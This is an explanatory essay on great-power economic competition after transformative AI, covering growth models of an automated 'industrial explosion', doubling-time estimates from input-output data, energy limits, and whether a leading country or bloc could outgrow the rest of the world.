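# Great-power competition after transformative AI: racing and restraint in the use of natural resources

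## What changes for states when machines can do the work

If transformative AI let machines do nearly all the work that people do now, in offices and laboratories as well as in mines, factories and fields, a state's strength would depend less on how many skilled people live in it and more on its factories, power stations, land and minerals. How hard each great power pushed the use of those resources, and whether any chose to hold back, would matter a great deal. Nobody has observed such an economy, so writers on the subject reason from growth models, physical limits, game theory, the history of treaties and their own judgement, which deserve different amounts of trust.

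### The basic terms

*Transformative AI* usually means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For competition over resources, the relevant definition is stricter and requires AI that can replace nearly all human labour. Systems that could run a law firm without lawyers and construct its new office without builders would meet this definition, but software that halves the hours lawyers spend on contracts falls well short.

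*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, covers the thinking part of the work. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) defines it as AI smart enough to do the work humans can do, at a competitive cost, so that one could give it a task as one would a contractor and expect a competent job. The cost condition matters because a system that did an accountant's work for ten times an accountant's salary would be impressive but would change very little.

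Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks AGI would bring physical automation. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, and people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Such machines could do skilled work when a person controlled them, but no controller was cheap enough to use everywhere. This argument from engineering history is persuasive about strength and precision, but it leaves open how long the new machines would take to build and debug.

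In an *automated economy*, machines run by AI can build more machines without human workers. Robots mine the ore, smelt it, cut the parts and assemble more robots, along with the power stations that run them. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a set of factories could together reproduce the whole set, so no single robot would have to be able to copy itself. The title refers to the very fast growth in physical production that would follow, because each round of output would include the workforce for the next.

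The usual measure of that speed is the *doubling time*, the time physical output takes to double. Output today doubles every few decades. With a doubling time of thirty years, it grows by about a quarter in a decade. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy would have a doubling time of roughly one year, which would multiply output about a thousandfold in a decade.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term *decisive strategic advantage* in 2014 for a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". A state that could disable every rival's nuclear forces without suffering retaliation would have such an advantage. A state could also have the advantage without using it.

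### What national power has rested on

Japan is very rich despite having few natural resources per person. Carl Shulman, a researcher whose work has shaped how people at AI companies imagine a world with AGI, cited Japan in a 2024 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He argued that if a country's population doubles, its output at least doubles once investment has caught up, because the newcomers bring every kind of labour at once.

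Computers have never had that effect. Shulman estimates that each doubling of the world's computing power has historically produced roughly a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue, because extra computation is of limited use when nothing else changes. The total amount of computing power has also been small compared with that of human brains. A leading AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and can now do computation comparable to a human brain's, but ten million of them would add only about an eighth of a percent to the computing power of the world's eight billion brains.

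A shortage of workers also limits the value of everything else. Binder points out that extra factories would stand idle today for lack of staff, which is why people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and why most investment goes to replacing worn-out equipment. If factories could also make labour, that limit would disappear. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour saves $720 a day and pays for itself in six weeks. This calculation leaves out electricity, repairs and the cost of running the AI, but the robot would be a remarkable investment even if those tripled the payback time.

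To replace human workers, a state would first need machines that can make other machines, which are scarce everywhere. Energy would be nearly as important, because it would determine how many machine workers the state could run. A human brain runs on 20 watts and a body on about 100. If machines were as efficient, which Shulman assumes but today's chips are far from achieving, one large nuclear reactor producing a gigawatt could power machines doing the thinking of 50 million people or the physical work of 10 million. The state would also need land for power plants, mines and factories. Binder believes many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base.

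The right to build belongs on the same list, although it is a matter of law. Once labour is no longer scarce, permission to build could be worth more than a workforce. Shulman noted that building restrictions in New York and San Francisco have pushed house prices to several times the cost of construction, while China and Dubai have built whole cities quickly.

Binder uses tables that record what each industry buys from every other. American military planners adopted these tables to learn how fast industry could switch to making arms. Binder's reasoning implies that a state with few people and an automated industrial base could field far more firepower than a populous state without one.

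People would still matter for a while, however. Davidson and Hadshar expect a first phase in which AI directs human manual workers, watching through phone cameras and advising each one in real time. Binder thinks the number of factory workers might even rise during the investment boom. A large industrial workforce could therefore still help a state while it was trying to get ahead.

Full automation would also make states less dependent on their citizens. Governments have needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder argues that this need has sustained political accountability. Without it, Binder warns, full automation "could make every state a petrostate". The essay The Intelligence Curse develops this comparison, arguing that governments build schools and courts because productive citizens bring in revenue and can threaten those in power. Most rich countries are still far from resembling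 Saudi Arabia, which takes about 75% of its state revenue from oil. Corporate taxes, through which AI profits would reach a treasury, supplied only 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD states in 2022. Resource money also doesn't determine how citizens fare. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per person. Oman and Equatorial Guinea, both autocracies, had similar resource income per head, but child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality was still 109. The argument rests on analogy, and the analogy may understate how little automated states would need their citizens, since oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

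### Three contests that are easy to confuse

Public discussion of an "AI race" is mostly about the race to build advanced AI, in which companies and governments compete for chips, researchers and better algorithms. An industrial race could follow, in which states compete to turn AI into factories, robots and power stations. At the same time, states would compete for the resources the factories need, which are land, minerals, energy and, eventually, places in space. The industrial race and the contest for resources have had far less attention, though their outcomes would determine who holds the physical means of power.

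Davidson and Hadshar give several reasons why the industrial race would start later and run more slowly. Office work leaves documents and recordings that AI can learn from, while data on physical tasks are expensive to gather. AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less. For robots, they guess a doubling time of one to four years. A company that has trained a powerful model can also run millions of copies at once, but someone has to build each robot.

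A state could therefore come second in AI and first in industry, a possibility that Tom Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from Forethought, the research organisation where both work. Robot production shows how different states could lead in AI and in industry. Chinese firms make about 97% of humanoid robots shipped, according to a report covered in *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026), which credits cheap hardware, a deep supply chain and heavy state backing.

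Humanoid robot shipments are still tiny next to China's human workforce of hundreds of millions, and estimates of them differ. According to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), two research firms counted 19,100 and more than 22,000 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, while a Chinese industry alliance counted over 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, writes that the robots have yet to prove they can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify production on this scale. China's lead is in making the robots, and it will matter much more if AI makes them useful.

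A state can respond to a rival's factory by building a better one, but it may never get back a resource site that the rival has claimed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper, lists "races to grab offworld resources" among the challenges that fast technological progress would bring, and warns that some of the decisions would be hard to reverse.

### Being richer, and being richer than a rival

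Much of the later argument depends on whether states want absolute or relative gains. A state makes an absolute gain when it becomes richer, and a relative gain when it becomes richer compared with a rival. Suppose two states each produce 100 units of output and could sign a trade agreement that would raise one to 150 and the other to 200. The first state's output would grow by half, but its share of their combined output would fall from 50% to 43%. A government that cares mainly about living standards would sign, but one that fears the other state's army may not.

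Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a case in which the United States develops AGI first and American companies want to sell AI services and new machines all over the world. If the government blocked those sales, American output would fall, but the American share of future world output could rise because other countries would have less to copy. Whether the policy is wise therefore depends on whether the government wants to maximize the country's output or its share of the world's.

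The two aims also differ in whether a state can reach a goal and then slow down. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is three or four years of growth if output doubles every year. A government that wanted only absolute gain could reach such a goal and then slow down, for example to spare a coastline or a mountain range. A government seeking relative gain has no such stopping point, because two equal rivals that both grow a thousandfold are still equal. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another. In the Forethought interview *How fast is post AGI growth*, Binder discussed why competition makes a policy of low growth unstable.

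Governments want both wealth and dominance, in proportions that nobody can measure in advance. According to Forethought's paper on outgrowing the world, Americans probably wouldn't readily shut other democracies out of trade to gain dominance if it made everyone poorer, including themselves. The paper describes it as more plausible that a bloc of allies would shut out authoritarian rivals, and cites the existing export controls on AI chips as a beginning.

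### How the question arose

Bostrom's 2014 definition established the stakes by describing an endpoint, and the obvious way to reach it was military. In a podcast interview ten years later, Shulman explained much of the economics. Once machines can copy themselves, the rate of growth no longer depends on the number of people, and the Earth's capacity to shed heat becomes one of the limits. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that runs the podcast, drew the political conclusion in its summary that a country which delayed joining in could find itself "outpaced and ultimately disempowered" by its rivals.

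Forethought addressed the subject in three 2025 papers. The March paper listed resource races among many other problems. In May, Davidson and Hadshar described the industrial explosion in what they called a rough research note. The August paper, also presented as speculative, asked whether a state could reach Bostrom's endpoint through economic growth alone, without aggression. Binder's 2026 series, which opens with *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, added a growth model that others can check, along with government data on what American industries buy from one another.

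This literature is small, and its writers build on one another. Binder names Shulman, Davidson and Hadshar as forerunners and used to work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Binder acknowledges that most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best, but replies that they mostly deny the premise, for example by assuming that AI stays roughly as capable as it was in 2023. The reply is fair, but it leaves doubts about the premise unresolved, because even a good model of an automated economy cannot show that one is coming.

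### Where AI stands, and when full automation might come

By late 2026, AI systems have proved theorems that had long been open problems in mathematics, and researchers at the leading companies have largely stopped writing their own code. The US government temporarily put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 under export controls days after its release because of its hacking abilities. Physical skills are further behind, with robots able to fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Binder, who described these developments in August, judged that current systems were still not close to AGI and mentioned a failed attempt to automate Binder's own job as a researcher.

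Forecasts of when that will change differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports an April and May survey of AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at prediction. For this survey, AGI meant a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of a date before 2039 and a 25% chance of one after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

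Five months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The forecast was based largely on estimates by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected similar revisions by other writers and devoted a section to sceptics.

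Recent experience supports the earlier dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Experts in the institute's own survey, for example, expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026; a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, before the survey closed. But eighteen months of benchmark results are weak evidence about when a machine could do every professional's job, and the gap between 2028 and 2050 is too wide to plan around a single date.

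Even the early forecasts concern desk work. Full automation also needs very large numbers of robots, and Davidson and Hadshar expect that producing the first few million humanoid robots would still take years after somebody had perfected one.

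## How fast an automated economy could grow

A two-year head start in industry matters little if output grows by 2% a year, but a great deal if it doubles every year. Output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. At 30%, output would double in a little over two and a half years. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy would grow even faster, based on data on how industries supply one another. An imaginary economy with two industries can illustrate his method.

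### Machines and energy: a worked example

Binder uses *input-output tables*, which show what industries buy from one another. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s and, as Binder recounts, used them in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Economists can combine these tables with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. They call this the *Von Neumann growth rate*, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to compute it.

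Suppose an economy has 100 machines and produces only machines and energy. A machine in a factory builds one new machine a year, which takes two units of energy. A machine in a power station produces eight units of energy a year. One machine in ten wears out annually. With 80 machines in factories and 20 in power stations, the factories build 80 new machines a year, using all 160 units of energy that the power stations produce. Ten machines wear out, so the economy gains 70, a growth rate of 70% a year. If new machines start work as soon as they are built, growth compounds during the year and the stock doubles in just under twelve months.

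Any other division of the machines would produce slower growth. With 90 in factories and 10 in power stations, there would be enough energy to build only 40 new machines, and more than half the factory equipment would stand idle. With 60 in factories and 40 in power stations, there would be spare energy, but the factories could build only 60 new machines. An economy can therefore grow at its maximum rate only with one particular mix of industries, and any economy with a different mix must change it first.

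A real economy needs one such balance for each industry. If x lists the output of every industry, then x = Ax + Dx + gKx, where Ax is what production uses up, Dx is what replaces worn-out equipment, Kx is the equipment in use, and g is the growth rate. The Von Neumann rate is the g at which all the balances hold and every industry's output is above zero.

### What American data imply

The first part of Binder's series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), applies this method to 398 American industries. It uses input-output tables from 2017 and government statistics on equipment stocks, rates of wear and how intensively plants run. Binder considers four cases, in which plants run as they do now, at full capacity within their existing shifts, with staff around the clock as in wartime, or without ever stopping. An automated economy would probably fall between the last two, because robots don't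 need shifts but equipment such as furnaces would still have to stop for maintenance.

He then adds costs one at a time. Expressed as doubling times in months, his growth rates are:

| Included in the calculation | As today | Full capacity, existing shifts | Staffed around the clock | Never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Plus robots and computing | 15 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
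| Plus costlier mining and energy | 16 | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Plus construction delays | 18 | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| Plus consumption | 36 | 28 | 26 | 15 |

Robots and computers add little because they are cheap compared with the value of the work they do. Binder again assumes a $30,000 robot, controlled from a data centre. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. Binder uses the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that matching a human brain requires a million billion calculations a second. On that estimate, one server running around the clock could replace more than a hundred people who each work 2,000 hours a year, and would pay for itself in about a week.

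Carlsmith's plausible range, however, spans a factor of ten thousand. Binder tests a case in which robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing. If plants run as they do today, the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1, not counting mining costs or construction delays. In a later essay, he claims that a tenfold cost increase would not affect growth significantly, but in this case the growth rate falls by about two-fifths.

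Construction delays matter because a half-built factory produces nothing. In an economy that doubles every ten months, steel that sits for two years in an unfinished building could have more than doubled in value elsewhere. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Binder assumes that materials for buildings wait an average of six months before they become useful, and that equipment waits one month. Since materials arrive gradually, a six-month average wait corresponds to about a year of construction. That seems reasonable for robot crews working day and night, if permits don't delay them.

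Consumption makes the largest difference to the growth rate. Binder's essay gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, which implies ten months if it reinvests everything. These figures leave out construction delays and costlier energy. Including both raises the doubling time at half reinvestment to well over two years, close to the 26 months in the table, which Binder gets from a standard economic model of how people trade consumption now against consumption later. So "roughly one doubling a year" fairly summarizes what the factories could do, but two years or more is a better guess for a society that also wants a high standard of living.

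Binder found similar rates for other rich countries. He could not find reliable Chinese data but expects China's rate to be somewhat higher, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less equipment for the same output. He also notes that the result agrees with earlier work that assumes full automation, including Robin Hanson's 2001 model and a 2023 paper by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek. In such models, once machines can replace workers completely, each extra machine adds as much output as the one before, and growth can continue as long as owners reinvest and materials are available.

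Records of what real factories buy are stronger evidence than most writing on the subject offers. But they describe factories with people in them, and applying them to factories without people requires an assumption. A reader who reposted the Forethought interview with Binder seems right in commenting that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

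### Faster recipes

In some respects the calculation is too cautious. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates doubling times of four to eight months if producers changed their methods to suit cheap machine labour. They could do without offices and driver's cabs. They could also build less durable machines, since a machine built to last thirty years would spend nearly all its life as a negligible part of a much larger economy. Some old methods would become attractive again. A 1947 steel mill, for example, employed far more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per ton of steel.

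Binder calls this part a grab bag and is most confident about the gains from removing what only human workers need. Construction delays also limit the gains. In an economy with a single product, the growth rate is g = A × e^(−gL), where A is the growth rate without delays and L is the delay in years. With A at 80% and a six-month delay, the economy grows about 59% a year. Doubling A to 160% raises growth only to about 98%, because a given delay reduces growth more when the economy is growing faster.

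### Why the first doubling takes years

Today's economy is a poor starting point for this kind of growth. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1% in the United States now, and primary metals make up nearly 7%, compared with less than 1%. The two-industry economy would be in a similar position if it started with 20 machines in factories, 5 in power stations and 75 making consumer goods. It could build only 20 machines in the first year, and 10 of those would replace old ones.

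To see how quickly the real economy could change, Binder has an imaginary planner direct investment across 71 industries without letting anyone's consumption fall below today's level. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* measures the economy's size by energy output, because every industry needs energy and power plants need so much equipment that capacity expands slowly. If plants run around the clock, half of output goes to investment and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. With 30% invested and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes nearly seven years. Machinery and metals grow much sooner because the planner directs resources to them first.

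Investing more than about 70% of output would not make the economy grow any faster, because there is a limit to how fast the industries that make capital goods can expand. Scrapping existing buildings and equipment would not help either. The American economy starts with about $50 trillion of them, but much of that is housing, which is no use for making factories, and people are using most of the rest.

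These times also depend on the starting point. Binder optimistically assumes that automated methods work well from the first day and that investors act at once. But companies would probably have built many robots and data centres before full automation arrived, which would shorten the times. We can't tell from input-output tables which effect is larger, so "about four years" is a rough central figure.

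### From AI-directed workers to nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages, and the evidence is weaker for each successive stage. They estimate that the first, in which AI directs human manual workers, could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. They reason that workers could become twice as productive, better organisation could bring a threefold gain, and former office workers could double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gives a twelvefold increase, which they round to ten. They cite studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average and the top firms about three times the average.

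A tenfold rise in production within a few years looks too high. Binder also concluded that differences in management, research, computing and education explain only about a third of the gap between good and average plants. The rest reflects factors such as location, pricing and measurement error, which better advice to workers would not remove. More productive workers would also need more steel and electricity. If energy output takes about four years to double even with full automation, a tenfold rise would require enormous cuts in the energy used per unit of output.

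The second stage begins when robots replace the human workers and factories can reproduce themselves. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar put the initial doubling time of self-reproducing robots at about a year, using two rough calculations. The first starts from American manufacturing, which adds value each year worth about half of its physical capital. This suggests a doubling time of two years, which they expect AI control and night work to shorten. The second compares a $100,000 robot with the $240,000 of work it might do in a year. This gives five months, which they lengthen because the robots would also need new factories. They trust the first calculation more and credit the idea to Binder and a colleague, so its agreement with Binder's result is not independent confirmation.

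They expect growth to speed up as producers gain experience. In many industries, costs halve with every one to ten doublings of production, and they guess one to five for robots. Suppose robot costs halve every three doublings, and the first three doublings take a year each. The next three would then take eighteen months in total, and the three after that nine months. This extrapolates from ordinary learning in factories to a scale that no industry has reached.

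The third stage, nanotechnology, would use very small machines that could build a wide range of structures. Davidson and Hadshar think such machines might double their numbers in days or weeks, because fruit flies can do so in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but they are weak evidence that anyone could design replicators able to build a modern economy. This stage is by far the most speculative.

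### Solar panels as a speed limit

Physics limits how fast machines could multiply, because building any energy source takes energy. The *energy payback time* of a solar panel is how long it must run to produce as much energy as its manufacture used. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gives the example of a panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day, so its payback time is ten days. An economy that ran on such panels could not double in less than about a week, even if nothing else limited its growth.

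Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. Most of a panel's mass helps it survive decades outdoors, so Binder designed one that would last a single year. It is a thin plastic film, which robots would roll out over the ground and pin down with steel staples. Including iron-air batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days, assuming its materials take as much energy to make as they do today. The thermodynamic minimum is about three days.

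Building smelters and factories also takes energy, and materials spend time in transit. After accounting for both, Binder finds that the shortest possible doubling time stays between about ten days and a month. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and on a battery catalyst that has lasted hundreds of hours in tests, far short of a year. Robots and computer chips have longer supply chains than plastic film, and their production might grow more slowly.

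The result is best read as an upper limit on growth speed. It makes doubling within hours very hard to believe for any economy that has to store and move electricity. Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days for nanotechnology that used its power on the spot. But a two-week limit on doubling time isn't evidence that an economy would ever get near it, and doubling in a year doesn't require anything so exotic.

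### What could slow it down

Some work may be hard to automate. Economists have long observed that when goods become cheap, spending shifts towards services that are still expensive, so an economy can automate nearly everything and still have modest measured growth. Binder accepts this but points out that he counts physical output, and expensive services such as babysitting don't prevent anyone from building factories. He argues that a factory task that still needed people would limit production only later. If one task in twenty needed them, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This works if those workers can do the remaining task. Former warehouse staff could probably inspect welds after some training, but they could not quickly replace process engineers.

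Chip production in particular could slow growth, because chip plants are extremely complex and slow to equip, and money may not speed them up much. Binder replies that data centres make up only about 0.5% of output in his fastest-growing economy, so the chip industry could start expanding early and tolerate long delays. He concedes that his tables could hide a bottleneck inside a broader industry. This is a real weakness, since most of his transition model has only 71 industries, and a few manufacturers of advanced chipmaking tools could matter out of proportion to their share of output.

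Limited consumer demand for goods such as cars is less of an obstacle to growth than it seems. During the growth phase, the main buyers of machines, steel and electricity would be other factories, and governments could buy weapons without limit. Whether owners would want so much output is a separate question.

Slow adoption deserves more weight than Binder gives it. He notes that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, and argues that a few years of delay hardly matter when AGI might come in 2030 or 2050. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but argue that how quickly people and organisations change will determine the speed of that transformation. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They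 treat such bottlenecks as problems to work on, and ask how drug testing could become faster. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor placed AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

Their argument is directly relevant to Binder's fastest estimates, which assume that AGI eliminates all regulatory delay. It also weakens his point about delay. A few years could decide which of two competing states is ahead, even if they matter little in a forecast of when the explosion will start, because one government might approve power plants and robot factories in months while the other took years.

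Economists' forecasts are much lower than Binder's, partly because they don't extend as far into the future. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a baseline. They point out that even Anthropic's economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario, although the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of 10 to 15%. Moll and Imas make no forecast for 2080 or 2100. Their view is compatible with Binder's if full automation comes late, or if it comes soon and the economy then needs years to reorganise.

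These forecasts also depend heavily on their inputs. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Daron Acemoglu and the team of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 but reached very different results because they chose different inputs. Binder replies that economists who forecast slow growth are denying the premise of full automation, but a country could have the technology and still be slow to permit, finance or build the factories.

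Recent data cannot show how fast an automated economy could grow. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff economists, found a steep rise in data-centre investment but only small effects on productivity and the labour market so far. Most firms used AI lightly or not at all. These findings are consistent with AI having modest effects, but also with full automation being a few years away. Memory chips have become more expensive because data centres need so many of them, which fits Binder's account of the early boom.

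### How much a head start would be worth

A lead of a year or two can matter even if growth is far below the physical ceiling. Suppose one of two equal states automates two years before the other, and the latecomer neither buys nor copies anything from the leader. If both economies grow by 5% a year, the leader's is about 10% larger. If they double every 26 months, as in Binder's case with consumption, it is nearly twice as large, and if they double every year, it is four times as large.

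Such a gap would take time to develop. In Binder's transition with half of output invested and a six-month delay, the leader's energy output would not yet have doubled when its rival began. About six and a half years after the leader started, it would have four times its original energy output and the rival a little more than twice its own. A state that got the same AI on the same day as the leader but spent two years deciding where to put its factories would be just as far behind.

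## Whether an industrial lead would widen, last or fade

A state's lead over a rival can be measured in size, as the ratio of their outputs, or in time, as how long the rival will take to reach the leader's current output. If both economies double at the same steady pace, the leader's output is 2^(L/T) times the rival's, where L is the lead in time and T is the doubling time. With yearly doubling, a two-year lead makes the leader's output four times as large. With monthly doubling, a six-month lead makes it 64 times as large. At today's pace, with output doubling about every thirty years, a six-month lead makes it about 1% larger.

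The gap in industrial capacity between two economies can widen even if the laggard stays the same number of years behind. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), pictures two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them increases, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If both later had to brake for the same obstacle, the distance would shrink again. Economies might also have to slow down as they approached the limits of technology or of the planet, and a laggard could then catch up with a leader that had stopped growing.

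### Why a larger economy might grow faster

In an August 2025 paper for Forethought, Tom Davidson examines whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. He begins with ordinary exponential growth, which keeps each country's share of the world economy constant if all grow at the same rate. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and if both grow at the same rate for a century, the ratio will not change.

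Davidson expects AGI to change this. The loop in which machines build more machines gives fast but steady growth by itself, as in Binder's calculations. Gaps widen only if the doubling time keeps shrinking. Davidson thinks it would, because the new loop would reinforce existing ones, such as the one in which a larger economy pays for more research.

He then assumes, for simplicity, that countries neither trade nor copy one another, so that each one's growth depends only on its own output. His illustration uses the formula Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t), where Y0 is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. With k at 0.01, time in years and starting outputs of 2 and 1, the formula gives:

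| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Ratio | Larger country's growth rate | Smaller country's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 | 10% | 1.7% |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 | 100% | 2.0% |

In year 50 the larger country's output would become infinite, so no real economy could follow the formula to the end. The larger country's lead in time never changes. The smaller country reaches an output of 2 in year 50 and 10 in year 90, each time fifty years after the larger one. Its output still falls further and further behind, because the same delay means a bigger gap as growth speeds up.

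Davidson estimates that economies would eventually have to double at least every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of world output. He finds doubling within weeks plausible at the limits of technology. Binder's energy calculations don't rule that out, but a country would have to get there before limits on land, materials and heat stopped it.

Whether the lead widens depends on where the acceleration comes from. Suppose one state's economy is twice as large as another's, and better robot designs reach both, cutting both doubling times from thirty years to one. The larger state is still twice as large, but the smaller one now needs one year instead of thirty to reach its rival's current size. If the larger state keeps the designs to itself, it pulls away. In Davidson's simple model, each country accelerates by its own efforts, and most of the objections he considers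 are to that assumption.

### Trade, foreign suppliers and later splits

Countries that trade grow together, so it may make more sense to compare trading blocs than single countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country got the same AI at once and the United States stopped trading, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to cut off everybody else and still pull away. With that share, it could also use the threat of a cutoff to insist on trade deals that preserved its lead.

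He thinks the United States might produce more than half of world output if it led in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would bring the American share to about 70%. That figure works only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, which would go from one-third to eight-thirds. Multiplying the American share itself, about a quarter, by eight would give twice the world's output. The British precedent is weak support for his view. Britain's share cannot have been more than an eighth when its rise began, the rise took generations, and other countries later caught up.

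A bloc wouldn't need such a rise, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. China could also pass half of world output if advanced AI required a huge industrial build-up. But total output is a crude measure of who would win, because it includes things like restaurant meals and rents that don't help make robots. A state with 40% of world output and most of the machine tools might be better placed than one with 60% and few factories.

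No country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, could not easily replace ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. Davidson argues that a leader could withstand the loss of trade. He supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third, which would leave their shares of world output unchanged. An economy would need about 1.6 doublings to recover, which would take 19 months if output doubled every year, 11 days if it doubled every week and nearly fifty years at today's pace. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output grew more slowly for a time but never fell.

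This reply works only if growth is already very fast and each side loses about the same share of its output. Suppose the leader produces 60 units and the rest of the world 40. If the leader's output falls to a third while the others' falls only to half, each side produces 20 and the leader has lost its majority. A country that designs chips but depends on foreigners to make them could easily lose more than its suppliers.

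Forming a bloc to outgrow everyone else could also set a precedent for splitting the bloc itself. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control the same share of output. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer not to form the first bloc. Davidson replies that they might gamble anyway, as coup plotters do, or use AI to make promises that nobody could break. They might also share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller faction could claim as its own. A single country would face less of this risk, since its government could stop half the economy from breaking away.

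I would trust the argument about governments more than the one about ideology.

The United States produces a quarter of world output and the allied bloc somewhat more than half, so the United States accounts for nearly half of the bloc's output. Once countries outside the bloc no longer mattered, it would be close to the threshold for outgrowing its allies too, and they could foresee this.

### How fast rivals could copy

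Technological diffusion is the objection that worries Davidson most. A laggard can copy technology that the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. AI has spread in the same way. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, it published a graph of how performance rose with computation, and the graph alone made similar systems easier to build. Rivals who buy access to a model can train their own on its answers, and those who buy a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

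The leader's own companies would speed this up. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so an American company with AGI could earn a lot by selling its services abroad. Davidson expects American AI to show German workers how to make robots with the machines they already have. The first generation of robots would then be in Germany and would build the next one there. German firms might keep most of the profit if several AI companies competed for their business, but a single American supplier could charge monopoly prices and take most of it. If Washington banned the sales, Chinese competitors might take the customers.

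Davidson therefore concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He is unsure whether anyone would try, but thinks an American-led bloc is the most likely to. A small group that had seized power might also try, using obedient AIs to run the government and to stop any trade that helped foreigners catch up.

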